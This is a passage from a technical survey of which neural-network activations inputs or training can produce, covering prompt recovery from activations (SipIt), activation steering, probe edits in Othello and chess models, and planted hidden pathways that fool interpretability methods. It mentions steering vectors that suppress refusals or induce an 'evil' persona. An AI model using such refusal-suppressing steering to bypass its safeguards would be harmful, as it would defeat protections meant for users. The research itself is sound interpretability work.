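which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Ten such layers in a row contain 20 units and show 1,024 patterns on inputs between 0 and 1, because each layer doubles the number. A single layer of 20 units with one input shows at most 21.

Networks with random weights rarely behave like this. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of patterns per unit volume of input space is at most

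(T × number of units)ⁿ / n!

where n is the number of inputs and is no larger than the number of units. The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly the biases cluster, and the formula contains no separate factor for depth. To produce many patterns, a unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. That requires either very large swings or weights and biases that fit together as precisely as those in t(x).

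The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns in trained networks. One network had two inputs and three layers of 32 units, and they predicted it would have about 96²/2 = 4,608 patterns out of 2⁹⁶ (roughly 8 × 10²⁸). They trained it to memorise random labels for random points, a task that should favour many patterns. The count rose but stayed within a small multiple of its starting value, whatever the step size. In networks that learned to classify handwritten digits, the count on a plane through the input space dipped slightly and then recovered.

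So the number of patterns on these low-dimensional slices changes little during training. Training can still replace some patterns with others, so these counts do not show that any particular pattern is unreachable.

### Why some activations are hard to rule out

If a pattern specifies the state of every unit in a deep network, the inequalities are again linear and easy to check. The problem is much harder when the pattern specifies only the units in a later layer, because the units in earlier layers may be on or off in many combinations.

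Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output is surjective, meaning that it can output every real number. Biases do not affect whether the network is surjective, and without them, doubling the input doubles the output. The network is therefore surjective exactly when it gives a positive output for one input and a negative output for another. It can be hard to find an input that gives the second sign, even though finding one that gives the first is easy.

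Their proof starts from a network of points with positive or negative weights on the links between them. The problem is to divide the points into two groups so that the links between the groups have a positive total weight. The corresponding neural network has one input x_i for each point and computes

Σ w_ij (ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i))

where w_ij is the weight of a link. The expression in brackets is the distance between x_i and x_j. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that some input gives a positive output exactly when a suitable division exists.

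A unit in a second hidden layer turns on when a sum like this is positive, so deciding whether any input turns the unit on is just as hard. A single input that turns the unit on proves that its on state is reachable, but no known method always gives a comparably short proof that it is unreachable.

Having few inputs makes the problem easier, but only to a limited extent. A direct method checks every region of the input space, and the number of regions grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, every algorithm's running time includes a power of the network's size whose exponent grows with d.

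### Different prompts give different activations

A ReLU layer can produce the same activation for many inputs. It outputs all zeros, for example, for every input that activates none of its units. But a language model accepts only finitely many prompts, and two different prompts almost never produce the same activation.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that, in transformers with smooth activation functions, different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. The result covers all prompts up to the maximum length, and it assumes that the initial weights are random and that training takes finitely many gradient steps of size below 1.

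For two different prompts, let h be the squared distance between their last activations, as a function of the weights. Because h is analytic, a single setting of the weights where h is positive proves that h is zero only on a set of measure zero, as with the determinant of a training step. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the weights can be chosen to pass only the last token's embedding and position through to the end, so the activations differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier tokens, one attention head can carry information about the first differing token to the last position.

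There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptional weights for all of them together still have measure zero. Training almost surely does not produce them, because it preserves densities. Someone could still construct an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing inside the model.

The researchers also looked for collisions in practice by comparing the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models. No two activations came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For Gemma 3 1B, they also took ten prompts with unusually close neighbours, added every possible next token to each and compared the results, about 343 billion pairs. They again found no collisions.

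### Recovering a prompt from its activations

If every prompt produces unique activations, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, does this when given the activations at every position in one layer. It relies on the fact that the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

SipIt starts at the first position and tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with up to about 10⁹⁴ for trying whole prompts.

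SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, including ten random strings of tokens. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. The method works even when the activations contain errors, as long as these are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It also recovered every prompt from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with the models' weights rounded to four bits, trying less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary on average.

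SipIt can also test whether a sequence of activations is reachable. If no token matches at some position, no prompt produces that sequence from its beginning. At the first position the test is exhaustive, because there are at most as many possible activations as tokens in the vocabulary. The test does not rule out the same activations appearing later in a longer prompt.

### Steered activations match no prompt

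Mishra and colleagues extend the argument to activation steering that adds λv to a layer's activation at every position, where v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. They prove three theorems about models with random initial weights and ordinary training.

The simplest argument is for a random vector v. The model accepts finitely many prompts, so it can produce only finitely many activations, and shifting an activation by v has probability zero of landing exactly on one of them.

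In practice, researchers usually calculate v from the model itself. They average its activations over prompts that show some trait, then subtract the average over prompts that do not. The second theorem shows that such a vector also almost surely leads to no match. Since v is now an analytic function of the weights, finding one setting of the weights without a match is again enough to prove this.

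Each set must contain at least two prompts. With only one in each, adding v to the second prompt's activation would give exactly the first prompt's activation. The proof also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. Prompts for chat models usually all start with the same marker, which violates the last condition, although Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet these conditions. The conclusion probably still holds, but it would need a slightly different proof.

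The third theorem covers vectors chosen to create a match. Setting v to the difference between another prompt's activation and the unsteered activation always makes the steered activation match the other prompt's at that position. But if the same v is also added at the next position, the steered activation there almost surely differs from the other prompt's.

Mishra and colleagues tested three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

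They then accepted the closest token at each position, even when it did not match. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise changed only a few tokens. The models responded to these reconstructed prompts as if no steering had been applied. Increasing λ moved the activations further from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of any other prompt.

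SipIt considers only prompts of the same length, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 example questions before the test question, each with a steered model's answer. Adding examples moved Llama's activations further from the steered ones, and more examples moved them further still, even though with 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. In another test, Llama copied a steered answer word for word when told to, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

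These searches covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The general claim rests on the theorems, which hold only for fixed weights. In a network with a bias at the end of each block, such as GPT-2, adding λv to that bias has the same effect as steering after the block. The original prompt then produces the steered activation without intervention. The activation is therefore training-reachable if some permitted training run reaches those weights, even though no prompt produces it with the current weights.

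### Continuous inputs can reach every activation

If the input can be any list of real numbers, however, many common architectures are surjective, as Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*.

Most modern transformers are made of blocks that normalise their input, process it and add the result to the original input:

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

The normalisation N rescales x so that its length stays below a fixed limit. Since f is continuous, f(N(x)) also has a maximum length, M. An input that gives the target y must satisfy

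x = y − f(N(x))

The right-hand side maps the closed ball of radius |y| + M to itself, so a solution exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The same theorem showed that every setting of the weights has a predecessor when the gradient is continuous and bounded.

A one-dimensional example is g(x) = x − 3 tanh(x), where tanh lies between −1 and 1 and takes the place of the normalisation. Different inputs can give the same output, since g maps 0 and about ±2.98 to 0. But g is continuous and runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it takes every real value. If x must be a whole number from −1,000 to 1,000, g takes at most 2,001 values and misses almost every real number.

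Prompts similarly restrict a language model's input vectors to those in its embedding table. A surjective stack of blocks can produce any steered activation from some list of input vectors, but those vectors may not all be in the table. The theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab is therefore compatible with that of Mishra and colleagues. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their result does not apply directly to attacks that use ordinary prompts.

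Their theorem holds for every setting of the weights, so such a block keeps this property throughout training. If the rules allowed every possible input vector, every activation after one of these blocks would be training-reachable, regardless of the rules on data, optimiser or number of steps.

Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result on GPT-2 by finding input vectors that made the last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in the training data. They also proved that one common design for controlling robots can produce almost any sequence of actions if its observations can be any vectors. Real sensors and surroundings may never supply the required vectors.

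Such an input can be hard to find even when a theorem guarantees that it exists. Mishra and colleagues optimised up to 15 vectors placed before a prompt, but could not reproduce the steered response. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows any vector at every position, whereas they kept the prompt itself fixed.

Surjectivity also depends on how the parts of the network are combined. An attention layer on its own can fail to be surjective, and so can a pair of layers with ReLU or GELU units between them. For example, if all the weights from a set of ReLU units to an output are positive, the output can never fall below its bias. A transformer that takes its own output vector as its next input can't produce every pair of successive outputs, because each block adds only a bounded amount, so the second output is always within a fixed distance of the first.

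### Controlling text is a different problem

In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues consider whether a user can prompt a language model into any chosen state. The state here is the text in the model's context window, not its activations. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with probability close to 1. Meaningful sentences are ones that people could have written, and the paper represents them as combinations of text from the internet.

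They conclude that a well-trained model is controllable in this sense, but they assume much of what the conclusion requires. One premise is that the model's map from one state to the next is surjective, which they support with informal reasoning but do not prove.

They also consider a conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding a token. For the user to be able to bring the last ℓ tokens to any chosen values, it is necessary that the model can produce every possible next token, whatever the latest ℓ − 2 tokens are. Their sufficient condition is much stronger. It requires that, with all the other tokens fixed, running one particular earlier token through all its possible values makes the model produce each possible next token exactly once. Real models are unlikely to satisfy this, because many changes to a single earlier token leave the most likely next token the same.

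Steered activations can be unreachable by prompts even if Soatto and colleagues are right about controllability. Many activations lead to the same next token, so a prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing the same activations. Llama produced the same text with different activations when it copied the steered answer.

### How much an exact mismatch shows

The non-surjectivity theorems are about exact equality between real numbers. A finite or countable set of points has no volume, so a random vector almost surely misses it, however closely packed the points are. For example, a random real number is almost surely not a fraction, but some fractions are arbitrarily close to it. A proof that no prompt produces a certain activation exactly therefore leaves open whether some prompt comes close enough to make no practical difference.

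Computers also store activations with limited precision. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time, so it has about

50,257¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁴

possible prompts. An activation in its smallest version has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, there are

2^(768 × 16) ≈ 10³⁶⁹⁹

bit patterns, far fewer than the number of prompts. Counting alone therefore cannot prove that any bit pattern is unreachable. It does prove that many different prompts share a last activation at this precision, which the injectivity theorem rules out almost surely for exact numbers. Neither fact contradicts the searches for collisions, which covered only a tiny share of the prompts.

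If prompts are limited to 786 tokens or fewer, there are fewer prompts than bit patterns, so some patterns must be unreachable. Prompts outnumber patterns once the limit reaches 787 tokens. At 32 bits per number, however, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ patterns, and even full-length prompts can produce only a negligible share.

A pair of neighbouring activations stored at 16 bits has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible values. Nearly all such pairs are therefore unreachable, although counting cannot show that any single activation is unreachable. This matters for steering, which changes the activations at many positions at once. But the count doesn't show that a particular steered pair is unreachable, because steered activations are not random bit patterns.

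A similar calculation gives some information about closeness. Consider a ball of radius ρ in 768 dimensions. If N prompts produce activations, the points within ε of any of them fill at most a share

N × (ε/ρ)⁷⁶⁸

of the ball. There are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of up to 20 tokens. With ε = 0.7ρ, they account for less than one part in 10²⁴, so almost every point in the ball is far from all of their activations. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, the same formula stops excluding anything once ε is larger than about one two-millionth of the radius.

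The limits in Jiang and Haghtalab's proof also provide a test that allows for approximation. Token embeddings have a maximum length E, and the j-th block can add a vector of length at most M_j. After k blocks, every activation that a prompt produces therefore has length at most

E + M_1 + … + M_k

If a steered activation exceeds the upper limit on the length of prompt activations by D, it is at least D away from every prompt's activation, so no prompt can produce it. Activations within the limit may also be unreachable, but this test cannot detect them. The limits are probably too loose to exclude steering at ordinary strengths.

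A steered activation is never further than the length of λv from the activation it replaced, so the original prompt already produces an activation within that distance. Finding another prompt that does the same would prove little. A more useful test is whether another prompt comes much closer. Mishra and colleagues found no such prompt in their searches, including with a version of Llama whose weights they had rounded to four bits. They don't establish how close prompts can come in general or when rounding makes an exact match possible.

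## What networks do in states that no input produces

A network computes an output from any activation, even one that no input could produce. Researchers who edit activations usually want to learn how the network handles ordinary inputs, so it matters whether an edited state leads to the same kind of computation as an ordinary one. Some of the clearest experiments use networks that play board games, because the rules determine which boards are reachable.

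### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it no rules and no picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory of particular games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 per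 cent when the training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible first moves.

The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from an activation whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network's activations.

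To edit the board, Li and colleagues chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They kept the probe fixed and changed the activation x by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board:

new x = old x − step size × gradient of the probe's error

They made this edit only at the latest move, but in five successive layers. Editing a single layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one example, the next layer changed the square back, and the correction stopped only after further edits.

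The test had 1,000 edits that produced boards legal play can reach and 1,000 that produced boards it cannot. For instance, a board with an empty central square is unreachable because the central squares start full and discs never leave the board. For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

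| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The network therefore computes legal moves from its representation of the board, and this computation still works for boards that no training game could contain.

Later work suggests why. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that short logical rules about the board accurately predict the activations of 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. Some of these units respond when a few squares along a diagonal make a particular move legal. An unreachable board can contain many such local patterns, which also occur in legal games.

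Singh and colleagues tested whether the units matter by switching off those that respond to one pattern. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8 per cent of cases where a different pattern made it legal.

The representation also turned out to be simpler than it first seemed. Linear probes had done poorly at telling black discs from white. As Singh and colleagues recount, Neel Nanda and others found in 2023 that linear probes distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's were over 99 per cent accurate from the end of layer four. Editing the network's internal state along these probes' directions also changed the moves it predicted.

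Probes can pick up accidental correlations, so Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared them directly by looking for linear maps that matched one model's activations to another's. The board features were very similar across models. With the full set of random games, under 0.1 per cent of single-move predictions were illegal, but the error rate was 3 to 6 per cent when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

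### Removing pieces from a chess model

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited the activations of a 12-layer model trained on 94 million online chess games. For each test position, they found the piece the model was most likely to move and subtracted a linear probe's vector for that piece on its square, scaled to half the length of the normalised activation.

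The edit raised the share of probability that the model gave to moves that would be legal without the piece from 41.0 to 88.8 per cent. A random vector of the same length as the edit left the model's top choice unchanged in almost 99 per cent of cases, so an edit's direction matters far more than its length.

Some edits removed a king, which makes the position illegal. The edits still worked consistently for most pieces and squares. The main exception was a black queen on a1, where black pawns promote. Davis and colleagues suspect that the model handles promotions poorly because they are rare in its training games.

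Two other kinds of edit did worse. One used features from *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These edits barely improved on the 41 per cent. The other added the model's own activation from six tokens later in the same game. This left only 62 per cent of the probability on moves legal in the later position, and 55 per cent on moves legal in the original one. Both activations came from a real game, but their sum might not resemble any activation a game produces.

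### An unreachable board is not an unreachable activation

The Othello experiment does not show that any activation is unreachable. A probe maps a whole region of activation space to each board and sometimes misclassifies legal games, so a legal game might produce an activation that the probe classifies as an unreachable board. Othello-GPT also accepts illegal move sequences. With different weights, the same 512-number activation could represent an ordinary board.

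The edits to reachable boards probably also produced activations that no game produces. In the chess model, different move orders that led to the same board gave similar but not identical activations, so one legal board can have more than one activation.

In Othello-GPT, the edits left the activations at earlier moves unchanged. Those activations almost surely determine the earlier moves, by the injectivity theorem for transformers. Only 60 tokens could then come last, so an input could produce the edited activation only if that activation equaled one of at most 60 vectors. Gradient descent on a probe's error would be very unlikely to stop exactly at one of them. The two sets of 1,000 edits therefore differ in whether the board is legal, but probably not in whether an input can produce the activations.

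### Mixing two natural activations

Activation patching often replaces only part of an activation, because a researcher suspects that one direction carries one piece of information. Let b be the activation on the base input, s the activation on the source input and d a direction of length 1. Patching along d gives

b + (d·s − d·b)d

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns one or more such directions by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. It looks for directions along which patching makes the network give the answer it should give if only that piece of information had changed.

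Grant and colleagues show that mixing parts of two natural activations can easily give an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 × r from the origin. The same problem arises for every natural region except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can vary independently.

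They also tested three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. Every method produced a set of activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

### Unusual, input-unreachable and training-unreachable

These measurements show that edited activations are unusual, but not that they are unreachable. Two ReLU units with identical incoming and outgoing weights illustrate the difference. Each computes ReLU(wx), where w is currently 1 and the inputs x range from 0 to 2 but are mostly below 1. Training can change w but keeps the units identical.

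| Activation | Unusual? | Input-reachable when w = 1? | Training-reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| (3, 3) | yes | no | yes, if training can raise w to 1.5 |
| (1, 2) | yes | no | no |
| (1, 1.001) | hardly | no | no |

Patching the second unit's activation on input 2 into the run on input 1 gives the state (1, 2). Ordinary activation patching can therefore produce a state that training provably cannot. The proof rarely applies to real networks, because their units almost never start out identical.

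If training can reach the current weights, any training-unreachable activation is also input-unreachable. An unusual activation is not necessarily input-unreachable, since a rare prompt can produce one, and there may be no prompt that produces a given activation even if it is very close to a common one. The theorems about steering concern only whether a prompt can produce an activation at fixed weights.

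### Harmless and pernicious edits

Grant and colleagues call some departures from the natural activations harmless and others pernicious. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, then adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change that layer's output or anything after it, however unusual the resulting activation is. An edit that changes only the size of a number also has no effect if later layers depend only on its sign. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim under test. Adding v still changes the individual products that add up to the layer's output, so it can matter for a claim about those products.

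A pernicious edit makes the network give the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs do not use. In one example, a layer's activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds three ReLU units:

ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network's answer is "class A" if the sum of the three outputs is positive. Class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on the second. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), neither of which turns on any unit.

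The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer becomes class A, as a researcher would hope, but only because the third unit turns on. That unit never turns on for a natural input. If the four numbers were outputs of ReLU units, the −0.5 would also make this activation training-unreachable.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. Here that is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two class A activations. It turns on no units, so the network no longer answers class A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from the unnatural part of the edit, but a mixture of natural activations is not always natural itself.

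An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When this number is between 0.75 and 1, the edited activation gives class C, although no natural activation would. At lower values the edit appears to work as intended, so a researcher who tested only those contexts would miss the problem.

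### The dispute about dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a similar problem. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and h₂ is always 0, though it would affect the output if it were not.

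Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from the input 3 into the input 1, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Patching h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. It instead uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which is normally dormant.

The activation (2, 1, 1) is input-unreachable because h₂ is 0 for every input, but it may still be training-reachable. The loss generally has a nonzero slope with respect to the weight into h₂, so one training step would usually make h₂ vary with the input.

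Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. In the test sentences, two people such as Mary and John go somewhere together, then John gives something to someone whose name is left out. The model fills in "Mary", partly by using information about which name came first. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries this information in the hidden units of a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 per cent means that the preference disappeared on average.

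| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| all the layer's hidden units | −8% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% |
| the learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |

The layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on later layers. If the direction had really carried the information, removing its part in those dimensions should have made little difference. A learned direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

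Wu, Geiger and colleagues, developers and users of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-unit example gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, and makes one of the other two directions disconnected and the other dormant. They argue that the distinction is less arbitrary in real networks, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

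Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, look at the training objective instead. They prove that the effect of patching an activation is, to a first approximation, the sum of the effects of patching its parts, if those parts are at right angles to each other. In the three-unit network, the sum is exact. Changing the input from 1 to 3 raises the output by 2. Patching along h₃ contributes 2, along (1, 1, 0) contributes 2, and along (1, −1, 0) contributes −2.

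Replacing part of a network's internal state can change the output more than replacing all of it, if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. The usual DAS objective favours such parts, because its loss keeps falling as the effect grows. In one small language model, replacing the value along a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not, on its own, better evidence that the network uses a learned direction.

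### A benchmark with planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful edits use the network's ordinary mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore off for every benchmark prompt, but an edit can turn it on. If a successful edit's answer changes when the researchers switch off the planted units, the edit worked through the wrong mechanism.

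The main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Some pathways used new units, and others added to the activation of either one or 64 existing units. In the hardest version, the pathway acted through 128 existing units and kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual. Altogether, Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations.

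They compared several scores for detecting wrong-mechanism successes using *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score that always ranks the two correctly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of AUROCs over all models and both tasks.

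| Score | Some units leave their natural range | Every unit stays in its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| downstream test | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| downstream test with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distances in the first two rows compare the edited activation with natural ones in the same layer. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction.

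On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing for every model, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. So did local PCA, which measures how far an activation is from a flat surface fitted to its natural neighbours. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while the ordinary mechanism often needs a larger change.

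The downstream test repeats the edit but forces each later unit to stay within the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrinks, the edit relied on activity outside that range. The test worked well when individual units left their natural range, but it was designed to detect that, and Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check.

The test was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activations closer to groups of similar natural ones before applying the limits usually helped, but the test still did no better than guessing on the pronoun task in the largest model. The exact scores are uncertain, since re-running one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some of them by up to 0.21.

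These results suggest that simpler checks can be unreliable. The *reward-lens* software (Nadaf, 2026) flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. But a patch that works through the ordinary mechanism can also have a large effect, and in the benchmark, Mahalanobis distance did not consistently identify which patches worked that way.

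DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual units out of range, they supplied most of the preference for the new answer in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. On the "is" or "are" task, they did so in at most 7 per cent of successes in GPT-2, but in up to 76 per cent in the largest model. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about how a network normally works.

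The planted units were inactive on the benchmark prompts, so an edit that uses one produces an activation that none of those prompts produced. Other prompts might still turn the units on, so this does not prove that no input can produce the activation.

### Tests on unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the downstream test to the same models without planted pathways. For ordinary patching, class-average edits and DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits on any task relied heavily on units outside their natural range.

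The researchers then tried a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions in which natural activations vary most. Success here might suggest a hidden pathway. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of the high-variation directions excluded, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes relied heavily on out-of-range units. The information was probably spread over more directions than they had excluded.

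In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task relied heavily on units outside their natural range, with one high-variation direction excluded. These units were normally active, not dormant, but took unusually high or low values. Liu and Chen call these cases candidate wrong-mechanism successes because, without planted pathways, they cannot confirm the mechanism. Later layers may also react to the forced limits, making the dependence look greater than it is.

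The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when no unit did. The test also covered only one type of layer, at the last token, so it could miss pathways in other types of layer or at earlier tokens.

### Keeping edits natural

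Copying a whole layer's activations, at every position, from one prompt into another of the same length always gives an input-reachable state, because the source prompt produces that state. The rest of the network then computes what it would have computed for the source prompt, as Tanyel and Ayvaz prove. But such an edit cannot show where in the layer the information is. Copying the activation at only one position does not guarantee an input-reachable state, because that activation may never occur alongside the others.

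For partial edits, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS objective. Let e be the edited activation and c the average of natural activations from inputs with the desired properties. The penalty is

½|e − c|² − ½ cos(e, c)

where cos(e, c) is the cosine of the angle between them. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the success rate. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty used in place of the usual objective reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of the search.

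Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways. The planted-pathway results support this, since the successes that relied on the wrong mechanism often had the smaller departures. The average c may itself also be unnatural, like the midpoint between the two class A activations.

Liu and Chen instead penalise unusual activity in later layers. They tested this on GPT-2 with the pronoun task. When the planted pathways pushed single units out of range, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. With restricted DAS, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps when an ordinary mechanism is available, but a success achieved under it is not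 always trustworthy.

In another approach, described by Liu and Chen, Luo and others trained a *diffusion model* on a network's activations. Diffusion models learn to turn noisy examples back into typical ones, so this one can move a steered activation towards the natural distribution. But it corrects only the edited layer, and the benchmark shows that an activation can look typical in that layer and still work through a hidden pathway.

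Making an activation typical also does not make it input-reachable, because a generative model can output vectors that no prompt produces. Replacing the edited activation with the nearest one that a prompt produces would guarantee reachability, but it could undo the edit. This happened when Mishra and colleagues looked for the prompts closest to steered activations.
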